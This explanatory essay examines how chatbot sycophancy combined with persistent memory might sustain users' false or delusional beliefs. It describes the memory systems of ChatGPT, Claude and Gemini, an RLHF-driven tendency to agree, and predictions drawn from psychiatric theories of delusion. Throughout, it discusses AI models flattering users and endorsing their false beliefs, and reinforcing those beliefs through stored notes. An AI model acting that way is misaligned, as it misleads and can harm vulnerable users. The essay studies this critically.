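# How chatbot memory and agreeable replies can together sustain a user's false beliefs

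## Delusions, agreeable models and memory across conversations

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tend to agree with the people who use them. Since 2024 their makers have also been adding persistent memory, which saves information about a user for use in later conversations. Either feature can be harmless, and memory is often useful, but together they might sustain a mistaken belief. For example, a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the memory system saves the suspicion. Weeks later, the chatbot presents it to her as background information about her life.

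Part of the worry comes from almost 300 reported cases in which long chatbot conversations left users highly confident of outlandish beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites these cases, which were collected by a support group called the Human Line Project. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis", which is not a clinical diagnosis. We cannot tell from a count of cases what the chatbot contributed or whether its memory played any part.

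A hypothetical user suspects that her colleagues read her private messages. One Monday, two of them mention a restaurant that she had named only in a message to a friend, and that evening she asks a chatbot what to make of it. Her suspicion is false, and the colleagues know about the restaurant because the friend told one of them. It is still reasonable for her to wonder, since colleagues do sometimes snoop. The chatbot cannot check, so a good reply would leave the matter open and ask how else they might have heard.

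### False beliefs and delusions

Only some false beliefs are delusions. Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026), in *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, quote the definition in DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual: "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". They point out that people form beliefs at odds with the evidence all the time, because everyone relies on rough rules of thumb. Odd or frightening content is not enough to make a belief a delusion either. Paranoid delusions are the most common kind, but mentally healthy people have paranoid ideas too.

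A clinician would learn very little from the user's suspicion on Monday evening. If the friend explains on Tuesday and the user drops the idea, she held an ordinary false belief for a day. If she instead concludes that the friend must be involved, and keeps explaining away new evidence in this way, the belief starts to fit the definition of a delusion.

Conviction is how certain a person is that a belief is true, which is different from fixedness, or how strongly the belief resists contrary evidence. Someone might be 95% sure that her colleagues read her messages but change her mind on seeing the access logs, while another person might stay about 60% sure for years, whatever the evidence. A short questionnaire can measure conviction, but fixedness can be observed only when someone encounters evidence against the belief and still holds it. An experiment in which a chatbot raises people's conviction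 has therefore not produced delusions, though it may have found something that contributes to them.

Psychiatric theory also separates the formation of a delusion from its maintenance, meaning whatever keeps it in place afterwards. Research has concentrated on formation. Lincoln and colleagues found 74 published models that covered maintenance, but only two were specifically about it. The distinction matters for chatbots because a system can do harm by maintaining a delusion it had no part in forming. The user got her idea from a remark about a restaurant, but the chatbot might keep her believing it.

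### Why models agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, so agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a technical paper, uses a stricter measure that counts only the endorsement of false beliefs, including beliefs the user implies but doesn't state. Implied beliefs are common in ordinary conversation. For example, if a user asks how to find out which colleague is reading her messages and the chatbot replies with five tips, it has implicitly endorsed her suspicion that a colleague is reading them.

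The tendency comes at least partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which developers show people pairs of replies and ask which they prefer. Developers use those choices to build a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like a given reply, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. If people even slightly prefer replies that take their side, the reward model scores those replies higher and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce them, even if nobody intends it. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses this formally, using a model that must choose between agreeing with a user and correcting her. When the feedback favours agreement, and the model's representation of what people want is too crude to capture their real preferences, training predictably produces sycophancy. It is less clear how strongly human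 choices favour agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of such choices and found the preferred replies only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate.

The pressure to agree also varied with the subject and with how open the user seemed to correction. An overall sycophancy score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will behave in a particular conversation. For example, a model that reliably corrects wrong dates could still side with a hurt user against her colleagues.

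### What chatbots remember

The simplest kind of memory is the current conversation. A language model stores nothing between replies, so the software sends it the conversation so far each time the user writes. This is why a chatbot can refer to something from ten minutes ago, and why its earlier messages influence its later ones. Models tend to continue in line with what they have already written, which is called model self-consistency. A new chat starts without the earlier conversation unless another kind of memory supplies it.

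Saved facts are short notes that remain after a conversation ends. The examples in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) include a user's preference for meeting notes with bullet points and a toddler's love of jellyfish. The user can ask the system to remember something, or the system can pick up details by itself.

When a chatbot searches past chats, it looks through the old conversations themselves for passages relevant to the new message. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT does this only when it is likely to improve a response. Claude at first searched past chats only when users asked, as Business Today's *Anthropic adds chat history recall to Claude* (2025) reported. Google's *Release Notes* describe a similar start for Gemini. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* later announced a setting, on by default, that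 lets Gemini learn from past chats without being asked.

A written user profile goes further, with software composing a running account of the person from many conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that writes such a profile for ChatGPT and revises it as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* introduced an editable summary for Claude. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a set of short topics that Claude updates during the chat is replacing that summary for most accounts.

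| | Saved facts | Past chats | Written profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI began a test in February 2024 and included free users from September 2024 | Paid plans from April 2025, with a lighter version for free users from June 2025 | OpenAI started background synthesis in April 2025 and added a readable summary in June 2026 |
| Gemini | Google gave subscribers the feature in November 2024 and widened access in March 2025 | On request for subscribers from February 2025 | Google began automatic learning of "key details and preferences" in August 2025 |
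| Claude | Topics saved during the chat, on by default for free and individual paid plans by August 2026 | On request from August 2025, now on paid plans | Anthropic offered a summary to business customers by September 2025; topics have since replaced it on most plans |

Gemini's use of past chats began rolling out to free users everywhere except Europe in February 2026 (9to5Google, 2026). Microsoft's Copilot has had memory since April 2025, when Microsoft promised in *Your AI Companion* that it would note preferences and build "a richer user profile". By late 2026, a person who uses one of these products with its default settings is therefore probably talking to a chatbot that remembers things about her.

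All of these systems except plain search need two steps. Extraction turns a conversation into short stored notes, and retrieval selects notes and gives them to the model in a later conversation. OpenAI grades its memory on whether it carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current. A note that the user's colleagues read her messages could do well on all three and still be false. By default, Anthropic keeps health, religion and politics out of Claude's memory, but Claude does remember the people in a user's work and life, and a suspicion about colleagues could easily be saved as information about them. In both ChatGPT and Claude, a saved memory can survive the conversation that produced it, so deleting the chat may not remove the belief.

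### The confirmation loop

The hypothesis that joins agreement to memory is the confirmation loop. It has five links:

1. The user states a belief. She tells the chatbot that she thinks people at work are reading her messages.
2. The model agrees, either outright or by giving advice that takes the snooping for granted.
3. Memory stores the belief. Extraction might produce the note "Colleagues read her private messages", which has already lost her "I think".
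4. The stored belief returns in a later conversation and makes agreement likelier. Three weeks on, she asks for help with a curt email from one of those colleagues. Retrieval supplies the note, and the reply treats the email as one more sign.
5. The user becomes more certain, or stays certain where she would have doubted.

The second, third and fourth links concern how software behaves, so researchers can test them with scripted users and thousands of simulated conversations, without human participants. Anyone with the right Gemini plan can try a crude version, because Google lets users regenerate a personalised reply without the personalisation and compare the two. The fifth link concerns the effect on a person. If memory makes a model agree more often, that is a reason to worry about users, but it does not show that anyone's convictions have changed.

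A loop can also run without any stored memory, because people remember. Chandra and colleagues describe one in which a chatbot's constant agreement builds "a kernel of suspicion" into a firm belief. In their mathematical model, the user voices an opinion, the chatbot replies, and she adjusts her belief and carries it into the next round. The user with the suspicious colleagues could keep such a loop going for months by bringing the subject up repeatedly, even with a chatbot that stores nothing between conversations.

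A stored note could lead a chatbot to support a user's false belief even on days when she doubts it or would not have mentioned it. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the opinion she voices in each round is a random draw from her current belief. A half-convinced user will therefore express doubt in about half the rounds, and a sycophantic chatbot will support that doubt, which gives her some chance of drifting back to the truth. A chatbot with the note "colleagues read her messages" on file might instead agree with the old belief when she arrives doubting it. This is an inference from how the model works, not one of its results, because the simulations include no persistent memory.

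### Three claims and a rival explanation

Three different claims are easy to confuse. The first is that agreement sustains false beliefs even without memory. The second is that memory sustains them even when the model takes no side, perhaps because a suspicion that keeps reappearing is harder to forget. The third and strongest is that agreement and memory together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

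Testing the separate and combined effects of agreement and memory takes four groups of users: one with neither feature, one with an agreeable model and no memory, one with memory and an even-handed model, and one with both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone starts with a suspicion, and that after a month their average conviction in it on a 100-point scale is 40 with neither feature, 48 with agreement only and 43 with memory only. Agreement has added 8 points and memory 3, so if the effects simply add, the group with both should average 51. That result would support the claims that each feature strengthens conviction on its own, but count against the claim that together they add more than the sum of their separate effects, while an average of 60 would support all three claims.

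Switching memory off recovers 3 points if the figure is 51 and 12 points if it is 60, so a designer has much more reason to fix memory in the second case.

Two things complicate the comparison. If the fourth link is right, memory works partly by making the model agree more. An experimenter who fixes the replies in advance, so that both agreeable groups see the same amount of agreement, therefore removes one of the main effects she is looking for. Memory might also help users. A system that recalled the friend's explanation about the restaurant could remind the user of evidence against her belief when she needed it, and the memory-only group might then end up below 40.

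A rival explanation is that the user would have kept her belief anyway, without any loop. Delusions often last for years, and Lincoln and colleagues note that even directly confronting people with contrary evidence seldom leads them to revise their delusions. Healthy people cling to some of their beliefs too. Six months of chat logs in which a user stays convinced and a chatbot keeps agreeing are therefore what we would expect if the chatbot made no difference. The user's certainty could also lead to the agreement and the stored notes, since a user who is already certain will probably raise the subject more often, and so collect more of both, than one who is losing interest in it.

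A chatbot's effect is even harder to detect when it maintains a belief instead of strengthening it. If a user's conviction is 80 in March and 80 in September, a before-and-after study will record no effect, even if her conviction would have fallen to 50 without the chatbot. Only a comparison with similar people who used a different system, or none, could show that the chatbot had sustained her belief.

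## Deriving predictions from theories of faulty reasoning

Theories of why delusions last are much older than chatbots, and they imply different predictions about how a chatbot's memory affects a user's beliefs. Of the 74 models that Lincoln and colleagues reviewed, 25 are cognitive-behavioural, 18 Bayesian, 11 neurobiological, 8 motivational, 6 social and 6 based on associative learning. The two models devoted to what maintains delusions come from the associative learning and motivational groups, which deal with factors such as reward and avoidance.

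Three other families of theory attribute false beliefs to how people handle evidence. In two-factor theory, the cause is an odd experience combined with a weak check on beliefs. In Bayesian theories, it is the weight people give to what they already believe, and in reasoning-bias theories, it is habits such as deciding too early. The evidence for all three comes from patients and from volunteers doing laboratory tasks, and none of it involves chatbots, so what each theory predicts about chatbot memory has to be inferred. The user who suspects her colleagues is a useful example for working out these predictions.

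### An odd experience and a weak check

Capgras delusion is the belief that a lookalike has replaced someone close. For example, a man sees his wife, agrees that she looks exactly like his wife, but concludes that she is a stranger. *Abductive inference and delusional belief* (Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton, 2009) traces the delusion to a broken connection in the brain. A familiar face normally sets off a small bodily reaction, measurable through the skin. In four studies, Capgras patients reacted no more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. The man still recognises the face, but the usual reaction is missing, and her being a stranger would explain why. He need not be aware of this reasoning.

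Coltheart and colleagues use invented numbers to show that concluding the woman is a stranger can be rational at first. Suppose the man initially thinks the probability that she is a stranger is 0.01 and the probability that she is his wife is 0.99. The missing reaction has a probability of 0.999 if she is a stranger and 0.001 if she is his wife. Multiplying each initial probability by the probability of the missing reaction gives 0.00999 for the stranger and 0.00099 for the wife, so the woman is now about ten times as likely to be a stranger.

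This cannot be the whole explanation, because some people with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes also lack the reaction but don't believe their spouses are strangers. Coltheart and colleagues therefore add a second factor, a fault in the system that revises beliefs. The man soon finds that the woman wears his wife's engraved ring, knows about his past, and has friends who vouch for her. A healthy person would give up the belief when faced with this evidence, but the Capgras patient explains it away, often by inventing small differences between the "stranger" and his wife.

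The second factor seems to be a weakened ability to check beliefs rather than a total loss of it. One stroke patient believed that her paralysed left arm was her mother's. When doctors ran cold water into her left ear, which activates the right side of the brain, she agreed that the arm was hers, but the delusion was back two hours later. A weakened ability could also explain why patients are often deluded about only one thing. Everyone has odd ideas, and even a weak check can dismiss one that soon passes. But the man's bodily reaction is missing every time he sees his wife, so the same odd idea keeps coming back.

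Coltheart and colleagues explain relapses in the same way. Family and doctors argue with the patient until he gives up the belief, and then they stop. The reaction is still missing, so the delusion returns.

The user's first factor is the restaurant remark, which involves no brain damage. In *Delusional Belief*, Coltheart, Langdon and McKay allow for cases like this, such as people who believe that aliens abducted them. For these people, the first factor is waking up paralysed and sensing creatures in the room, and the second may be an existing sympathy for New Age ideas. The user's second factor might be a settled view that offices are full of spies.

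Without memory, the coincidence is over by Tuesday, and even a weak check should be enough to dismiss the suspicion. A chatbot that remembers the suspicion can bring it up again whenever she asks about a colleague, so a passing idea comes to persist more like the man's missing reaction. Two-factor theory therefore concerns the fourth and fifth links of the loop, and it predicts that memory will do most harm to people who are poor at evaluating beliefs. Agreement matters partly because an agreeable chatbot does not argue the other side. An even-handed chatbot with a good memory could instead keep bringing up the friend's explanation after the friend has stopped repeating it.

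This application of the theory would be weakened if memory prolonged false beliefs equally in good and poor evaluators, or if poor evaluators dropped the suspicion just as fast with the note on file as without it. The analogy is also imperfect, because the missing reaction is evidence, whereas the note is only the user's own conclusion. The prediction therefore depends on her treating the note's reappearance as new evidence.

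In *Delusional Inference*, McKay raises several objections, the most serious about timing. If the second factor stops a man from taking in new evidence, it should also stop him from taking in the missing reaction. He would have to develop the first factor, adopt the belief, and then develop the second factor before anyone had time to contradict him. McKay also considers the starting probability far too high. A man who gives the impostor idea 1 chance in 100 each day should expect an impostor more than three times a year. If he expects one every ten years, the same calculation gives the idea a probability of 21%, and he should reject it.

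Coltheart and colleagues could answer the timing problem by saying that a weakened system may still register a daily event while missing a friend's occasional reassurance. McKay prefers to replace the second factor with a bias in which the deluded person gives too little weight to how likely an idea was beforehand and too much to how well it explains what he has just noticed. Even a slight bias of this kind brings the probability of the stranger idea back to 91%, despite the much lower starting probability.

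In McKay's version, a deluded person too readily accepts an explanation that fits neatly, so the chatbot using the note to explain a curt email is a greater danger than the note merely reappearing. A good rival explanation should help her, but perhaps only partly. If the friend's story and the snooping story explain the restaurant remark equally well, and she ignores how rare snooping is, she will give the snooping story about a 50% chance.

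Some philosophers doubt that a second factor is needed. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* reports the argument that the default explanation should be a single factor, the odd experience. If they are right, a chatbot's memory might prolong the suspicion in people who evaluate beliefs well too.

### Strong beliefs and weak evidence

Bayesian theories describe belief as a running compromise between expectation and evidence. Sterzer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis*, set out the version known as predictive coding, in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong. It uses three terms:

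- A prior is what someone believes before the new evidence arrives.
- A prediction error is the gap between the evidence and what the prior led her to expect.
- Precision is how reliable the brain takes the prior or the evidence to be. Mathematically, it is one divided by the variance, so a vague belief has low precision.

In the simplest case, the new estimate is the old one plus a fraction of the prediction error. That fraction is the precision of the evidence divided by the combined precision of the evidence and the prior. Suppose the user rates how much her colleagues pry at 80 out of 100, but an estimate based on her account's access logs would be 10. The prediction error is −70. If she treats her prior and the logs as equally precise, her estimate falls halfway, to 45. If she treats her prior as nine times as precise as the logs, it falls only a tenth of the way, to 73.

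The standard predictive-coding account of psychosis starts from priors with too little precision, although a fixed belief would seem to suggest priors with too much. When priors are imprecise, sensory evidence counts for too much, and events that other people would ignore seem surprising and important. Lincoln and colleagues place a well-known theory by Paul Fletcher and Chris Frith among accounts of this kind. In that theory, false prediction errors leave the person surprised and unsure, and a delusion relieves the uncertainty by explaining the errors. Some evidence fits this account. People with psychosis are less prone to visual illusions, which depend on priors.

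This is puzzling, since someone with weak priors should change her mind easily. The usual answer is that the brain makes predictions at many levels, from simple sights and sounds to other people's intentions. Stronger priors at the high levels may develop to compensate for weak ones at the low levels. *A continuum hypothesis of psychotomimetic rapid antidepressants* describes an extension of this idea, in which weak perceptual priors are perhaps more pronounced early in an illness and strong high-level beliefs take over later. At work, the user might first find every glance and pause significant. The belief "They are reading my messages" explains all of them, and she then interprets later glances in light of it.

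Other Bayesian models explain differently why delusions become fixed. Lincoln and colleagues describe one in which early interpretations outweigh later evidence, and another, by Fineberg and Corlett, in which the delusion protects the person's other beliefs from growing uncertainty.

For chatbots, these theories mainly concern the fifth link, because they treat an agreeing reply as evidence. Suppose the user receives three agreeing replies before she sees the access logs, and that her prior, the logs and each reply have a precision of 1. If she treats the replies as independent, she adds their precision to that of her prior, for a total of 4. Her estimate stays at 80 because the replies matched what she already thought. But the logs then carry a fifth of the total weight, so they move her estimate 14 points instead of 35. A questionnaire about how much her colleagues pry would have shown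 no change before she saw the logs, even though her belief had become much harder to shift.

Without memory, a user who suspects a friend has to bring up her suspicion to hear it confirmed, and she may notice that the chatbot is echoing her. With memory, the chatbot can confirm it in an answer about something else, which looks more like independent evidence. Bayesian theories therefore predict that users with memory on will revise their beliefs less when they see the logs. If early interpretations dominate, a note saved before the friend explained herself should also do more harm than one saved afterwards. The Bayesian theories would lose support if users revised their beliefs equally with memory on and off, despite hearing more apparently independent agreement with it on.

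The main objection to this approach is that it can explain almost any result. *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions* describes the core problem as too much precision in sensory evidence, while *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* describes schizophrenia as too much weight on priors. The models are also poorly constrained, according to *The promise of layer-specific neuroimaging for testing predictive coding theories of psychosis*, because researchers have few direct measures of the brain processes involved. Lincoln and colleagues add that a general fault in weighing evidence should produce many distorted beliefs rather than just one.

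Sterzer and colleagues reply that the brain may set precision somewhat independently at each level and in each sense, so seemingly contradictory findings can both be right. In one study of healthy people looking at ambiguous images, those prone to hallucinations relied more on prior knowledge, while those prone to delusions relied less on it for the details. The reply is reasonable, but it yields a prediction only if researchers can specify in advance which level is at fault. A chatbot study could avoid part of this problem by measuring how much people's beliefs change when they see the same evidence, regardless of the brain mechanism involved.

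Parrott raises a different objection in *Bayesian Models, Delusional Beliefs, and Epistemic Possibilities*, which argues that people with Capgras delusion also regard more things as possible than other people do. A chatbot that takes an outlandish idea seriously might have a similar effect by adding an explanation that the user would not otherwise have considered.

### Three habits of reasoning

Reasoning-bias theories do not have to assume that part of the brain is broken. Many of them suggest that people with delusions have a stronger form of a bias that everyone has to some degree. The most studied example is jumping to conclusions, or deciding on very little evidence.

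In a 1988 experiment using the classic beads test, which McKay describes, Huq and colleagues drew beads from one of two hidden jars, one with 85 red beads and 15 yellow, the other with the proportions reversed. Participants could see up to 20 beads before saying which jar they came from. Those with delusions asked for fewer beads than the comparison group, and nearly half of them decided after one. Deciding that early is hasty but not absurd, because if both jars are equally likely at the start, one red bead makes the mostly red jar 85% likely, and a second red bead raises that to 97%. Participants usually have no financial reason to wait for the second bead.

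*Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* cites more than 50 studies, most of which found hasty decisions among people with delusions and psychosis. But *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* used a version of the task with fish and found jumping to conclusions in 53% of 300 patients and 41% of 51 healthy people, a difference that could be due to chance. It also found no significant correlation between the bias and conviction. Jumping to conclusions might explain why the user settled on snooping after one coincidence, but not why she would still believe it in September.

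Two other biases apply at that later stage. Confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks, would affect what the user asks the chatbot. The bias against disconfirming evidence, the habit of dismissing contrary evidence, would affect how she responds to an unwelcome answer.

The strongest association in these studies is with a broader trait called belief inflexibility. *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, a review of meta-analyses, gives these effect sizes:

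| What inflexibility goes with | Who took part | Size of the association |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction in the delusion | Patients with delusions | Medium to large |
| Overall severity of delusions | Patients with psychotic disorders | Medium |
| Preoccupation with the delusion | Patients with delusions | Small |
| Distress about the delusion | Patients with delusions | Small |
| Psychotic-like experiences | Participants in analogue studies, which look at milder forms of symptoms | Small |

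The first figure is hard to interpret because someone who is certain of a belief will probably also seem inflexible about it. For the bias against disconfirming evidence, Lincoln and colleagues find even the correlations unconvincing.

Each habit affects the loop at a different point. Jumping to conclusions affects the first and third links, because a hasty user states a firm belief early and the memory system can save it before she learns more. Her next conversation would start from her current views if memory were off, but with memory on it can start from the saved belief, so memory should affect hasty users most.

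Confirmation bias also begins at the first link, but it doesn't require sycophancy. A user who believes her colleagues are reading her messages can ask even a neutral chatbot for more evidence of it, and memory gives the chatbot more details of her life to search for examples. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) suggests that confirmation bias may be more relevant than the thinking problems of schizophrenia when a chatbot user has no history of psychosis.

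The bias against disconfirming evidence acts at the fifth link and leads to a more pessimistic prediction. The user dismissed her friend's explanation on Tuesday, so she should dismiss it again when the chatbot recalls it three weeks later. If people who score high on the bias revised their beliefs as readily as everyone else when reminded of the evidence, that would count against this theory. More generally, if scores on these tests don't predict whose beliefs the chatbot's memory prolongs, the biases probably play little part in sustaining those beliefs.

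The main objection is that correlations can't show that a bias keeps a delusion going. To show that, researchers would have to reduce the bias and see the delusion weaken markedly. Lincoln and colleagues know of no bias for which anyone has shown this. *The cognitive neuropsychology of delusions*, an early statement of two-factor theory, also calls "mere bias" inadequate to explain bizarre beliefs that survive overwhelming counter-argument.

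Defenders can reply that the tasks are poor measures, which would hide a real effect. They can also note that healthy people cling to beliefs too, which is why Lincoln and colleagues think a severe deficit is unlikely to be necessary. The second reply fits the user's case well, because suspecting colleagues of snooping isn't bizarre.

### Whether better evidence should help

*Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* calls the conflict between prediction-error and two-factor accounts "more apparent than real", because they describe delusions at different levels, and *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* argues that the two can be combined. The two accounts still make different predictions about what would help a user whose suspicion has been in the chatbot's memory for a month, such as showing her access logs that confirm nobody opened her messages, or deleting the saved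 note.

| Theory | Showing her the logs | Deleting the note |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor theory | Works if the evidence is strong, but the suspicion may return once people stop mentioning it | Helps, because the suspicion stops coming back |
| McKay's version | Works best alongside a good explanation of how the colleagues knew about the restaurant | Helps if the chatbot then stops explaining new events as snooping |
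| Bayesian theories | Works less well the more agreement she has already heard | Prevents further harm, but her belief stays hard to shift |
| Bias against disconfirming evidence | Does little, because she dismisses the logs | Does little, because she still dismisses evidence against the belief |

Results from therapy roughly test the predictions about evidence. In cognitive behavioural therapy for delusions, therapist and patient examine the evidence for other explanations together. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay argue that this therapy can work even when brain damage caused the delusion, because the patient's ability to evaluate beliefs is only weakened. Lincoln and colleagues report that the effects tend to be small. A small average effect could mean that most patients improve slightly or that a few improve a lot. Under two-factor theory, we would expect larger gains among patients whose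 ability to evaluate beliefs is least impaired.

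## Deriving predictions from theories of reward, avoidance and social influence

Discussing the evidence may help patients so little because something other than evidence sustains their delusions. Lincoln and colleagues suggest that therapy might work better if patients also found another source of whatever the delusion gives them, such as a sense of control. Their suggestion comes from theories in which a belief lasts because of what it brings or prevents. In social theories, a belief lasts because others join in with it or fail to correct it. Some of these social theories are about chatbots, but the others are older, so their predictions about chatbot memory are again inferences.

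### Relief and self-esteem

Not knowing what is going on is unpleasant, and an explanation ends that feeling. Many theorists think this relief acts as a reward for accepting the explanation, whether or not it is true, and makes the person more likely to return to it. *Understanding delusions* (2009) calls this relief "insight relief" and argues that it fixes the explanation firmly in memory. *Cognition-Emotion Dysinteraction in Schizophrenia* (2012) adds that the explanation may grow stronger each time a later odd experience brings it back to mind.

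On Monday evening, the user is uneasy about the restaurant remark. A chatbot that agrees with her ends the uncertainty at once, so this theory concerns the second and fifth links of the loop. If memory is on, the chatbot can offer the same explanation for the curt email three weeks later and for whatever puzzles her after that, whereas without memory she has to make the connection herself. The theory also implies that even a sensible reply may not be enough if it leaves the matter open, because it brings no relief. The friend's explanation should work better, since any explanation that settles the matter should be rewarding.

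One objection to the theory is that delusions cause distress, damage relationships and lead people to lose their jobs, which seems too much harm to accept for a moment's relief. Lincoln and colleagues answer that people can hardly foresee these harms when the delusion begins, and that giving it up later might be even more harmful. But they also find little direct research on whether delusions bring short-term benefits. Researchers could ask chatbot users how uneasy they feel just before and just after each reply. It would count against the theory if agreement brought no relief, or if the most relieved users were no more convinced than other users a week later.

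In motivational theories, the content of a belief can also be rewarding. According to one, blaming other people for bad events protects a person's self-esteem. If the user's colleagues have been cool towards her, it may hurt less to think that they are snooping than that they dislike her. According to another, the person weighs the risks, and wrongly trusting a snooper seems worse than wrongly suspecting an innocent colleague. Lincoln and colleagues speculate that the longer someone has acted on a delusion, the more shameful it becomes to abandon it.

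These theories concern the fifth link. With memory on, a chatbot reminds the user how much she has invested in the suspicion when it refers to months of trouble with her colleagues, whereas with memory off, she can quietly stop mentioning it. The self-esteem theory also predicts that sympathy and agreement will have different effects. A chatbot that kindly doubts the snooping should weaken the belief more than one that corrects her coldly, because she won't feel foolish or disliked.

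People with delusions tend to have low self-esteem, but the delusions could have lowered it. Better evidence against the theory would be a study that raised users' self-esteem in some other way and found their conviction unchanged.

### Precautions that hide the evidence

Daniel Freeman and Philippa Garety, two British psychologists, see a persecutory delusion as a mistaken belief about a threat. People who feel threatened take precautions, which psychologists call safety behaviours, and these can prevent them from learning they were safe all along. A patient who hurries off a bus may conclude that leaving quickly is why nobody attacked him. According to *Targeting Recovery in Persistent Persecutory Delusions*, worry also contributes, because it "brings implausible ideas to mind, keeps them there" and makes them more distressing.

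Freeman, Bradley and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual reality in the treatment of persecutory delusions*, tested the theory on 30 patients who reported using safety behaviours around other people. The patients wore headsets and spent about half an hour on a simulated underground train and in a simulated lift, with more and more computer-generated passengers. The researchers randomly assigned half to keep up their usual precautions and half to drop them. Before the first crowded scene, both groups rated their conviction at about 66 out of 100. After the last one, the average was 71 among those who kept their precautions and 45 among those who dropped them.

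That is strong evidence for such a small study, because both groups saw the same harmless passengers. But the study took place in one day, and the instructions for dropping precautions also told patients more firmly that they would be fine without them, which could explain some of the difference.

Schönig, Lincoln and Krkovic (2026), in *Safety behaviors maintain persecutory ideation in individuals with psychotic disorders*, sent 64 patients ten smartphone questionnaires a day during a week of ordinary life. Patients who took more precautions than usual tended to report more persecutory thoughts at the next questionnaire, about 80 minutes later, and more persecutory thoughts also predicted more precautions. The effects were small (standardised coefficients of 0.13 and 0.16), and patients missed a third of the questionnaires. The study also bears on the relief theory, because precautions predicted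 more distress at the next questionnaire, although any relief could have faded within those 80 minutes.

A user who believes her colleagues are reading her messages might stop naming places in them. If nobody at work then mentions her plans, she can credit the precaution instead of concluding that nobody was reading. A chatbot encourages such precautions when it gives her tips for hiding her messages, even if it adds that snooping is unlikely. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, Hudon and Stip (2025) suggest that asking for validation can itself become a "digital safety behavior", which calms the user but prevents her from learning whether her belief is true. For example, she might ask the chatbot about her colleagues every evening and never ask the colleagues.

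With memory on, the chatbot can keep her precautions going by building them into later advice, such as by suggesting she raise a problem by phone because she avoids writing things down. With memory off, it will do so only if she mentions them again. The theory would lose support if users who followed such advice dropped their suspicions as quickly as users who took no precautions. Lincoln and colleagues point out that the theory does not easily explain grandiose delusions, which need not involve fear, or patients who go on meeting people and still don't change their minds.

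### Reminders that strengthen a belief

Reconsolidation theory implies that a chatbot could do harm just by bringing up the subject of a false belief, whereas in the theories discussed so far it does harm by explaining, agreeing or advising.

The theory comes from research on learned fear. If a tone always precedes a shock, an animal comes to fear the tone. If the tone then keeps sounding without a shock, the fear fades, a process called extinction. The animal still remembers the original lesson but has learned a second one that competes with it. In reconsolidation, by contrast, recalling a memory can make it briefly changeable, and the brain then stores it again, sometimes in a stronger form. *Delusions and prediction error* (2015) describes an experiment on crabs that produced both effects. Extinction began when events clearly contradicted what the crabs had learned, while a reminder that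 did not contradict it strengthened the fear memory.

Corlett, Krystal and colleagues (2009), in *Why Do Delusions Persist?*, propose that each false prediction error brings the delusion back to mind as an explanation. If nothing disproves it at that moment, the brain stores it again, stronger than before. The new event can become part of the memory, which would help explain why delusions absorb contrary evidence so easily. *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* gives the example of a person with Capgras delusion who sees relatives hug the supposed impostor and decides that they are in on the deception.

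Corlett, Cambridge and colleagues (2013), in *Ketamine Effects on Memory Reconsolidation Favor a Learning Model of Delusions*, tested part of the theory on 18 healthy volunteers. They used ketamine, an anaesthetic that can briefly cause psychosis-like experiences. The procedure took three days:

1. Volunteers saw two pictures of spiders. A loud noise followed one of them 70% of the time.
2. They received either ketamine or a placebo, and saw the noise-related picture once, without the noise.
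3. With no drug, they saw the pictures repeatedly while the researchers measured how much their skin sweated, a sign of fear.

Each volunteer completed the procedure twice, once with each drug, at least a month apart. On the third day, they reacted more strongly to the picture they had seen on ketamine. The effect was larger in people whose brains had responded unusually to prediction errors in an earlier scan, as the theory predicts. A follow-up with eight people, using fruit juice instead of noise, partly replicated the result.

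The experiment supports the theory only indirectly. Every volunteer saw the reminder in both sessions, so the comparison measures the effect of ketamine when someone is reminded, not the effect of the reminder alone. *The effect of ketamine on the consolidation and extinction of contextual fear memory* (2018) found that the drug weakened extinction in rats. The paper treats this as support for the theory, but weaker extinction could also leave a fear intact without any reminder strengthening it. Lincoln and colleagues add that researchers still don't know when a reminder will lead to reconsolidation rather than extinction, and that reconsolidation may sometimes help extinction. The experiment also involved a fear of spider pictures, which is very different from a belief about colleagues.

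Corlett and colleagues connect the two through the illusory truth effect, in which judging whether a statement is true makes people more inclined to believe it later. Patients with delusions are especially prone to this effect when the statement concerns their delusion. The effect also occurs in healthy people, so it would apply to ordinary false beliefs too.

If the user asks for help with the curt email, the chatbot might add, without taking a side, that she once wondered whether her colleagues were reading her messages. Reconsolidation theory predicts that this reminder will strengthen her suspicion because it brings the idea back without disconfirming it. The theory therefore concerns the fourth and fifth links and does not require the second. It gives a reason to expect memory to sustain false beliefs even when the model doesn't agree with them. With memory on, conviction should rise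 with the number of unprompted reminders, even among users who have heard equal amounts of agreement, but notes that the chatbot stores and never uses should not raise it. With memory off, only her own thoughts and events at work will remind her.

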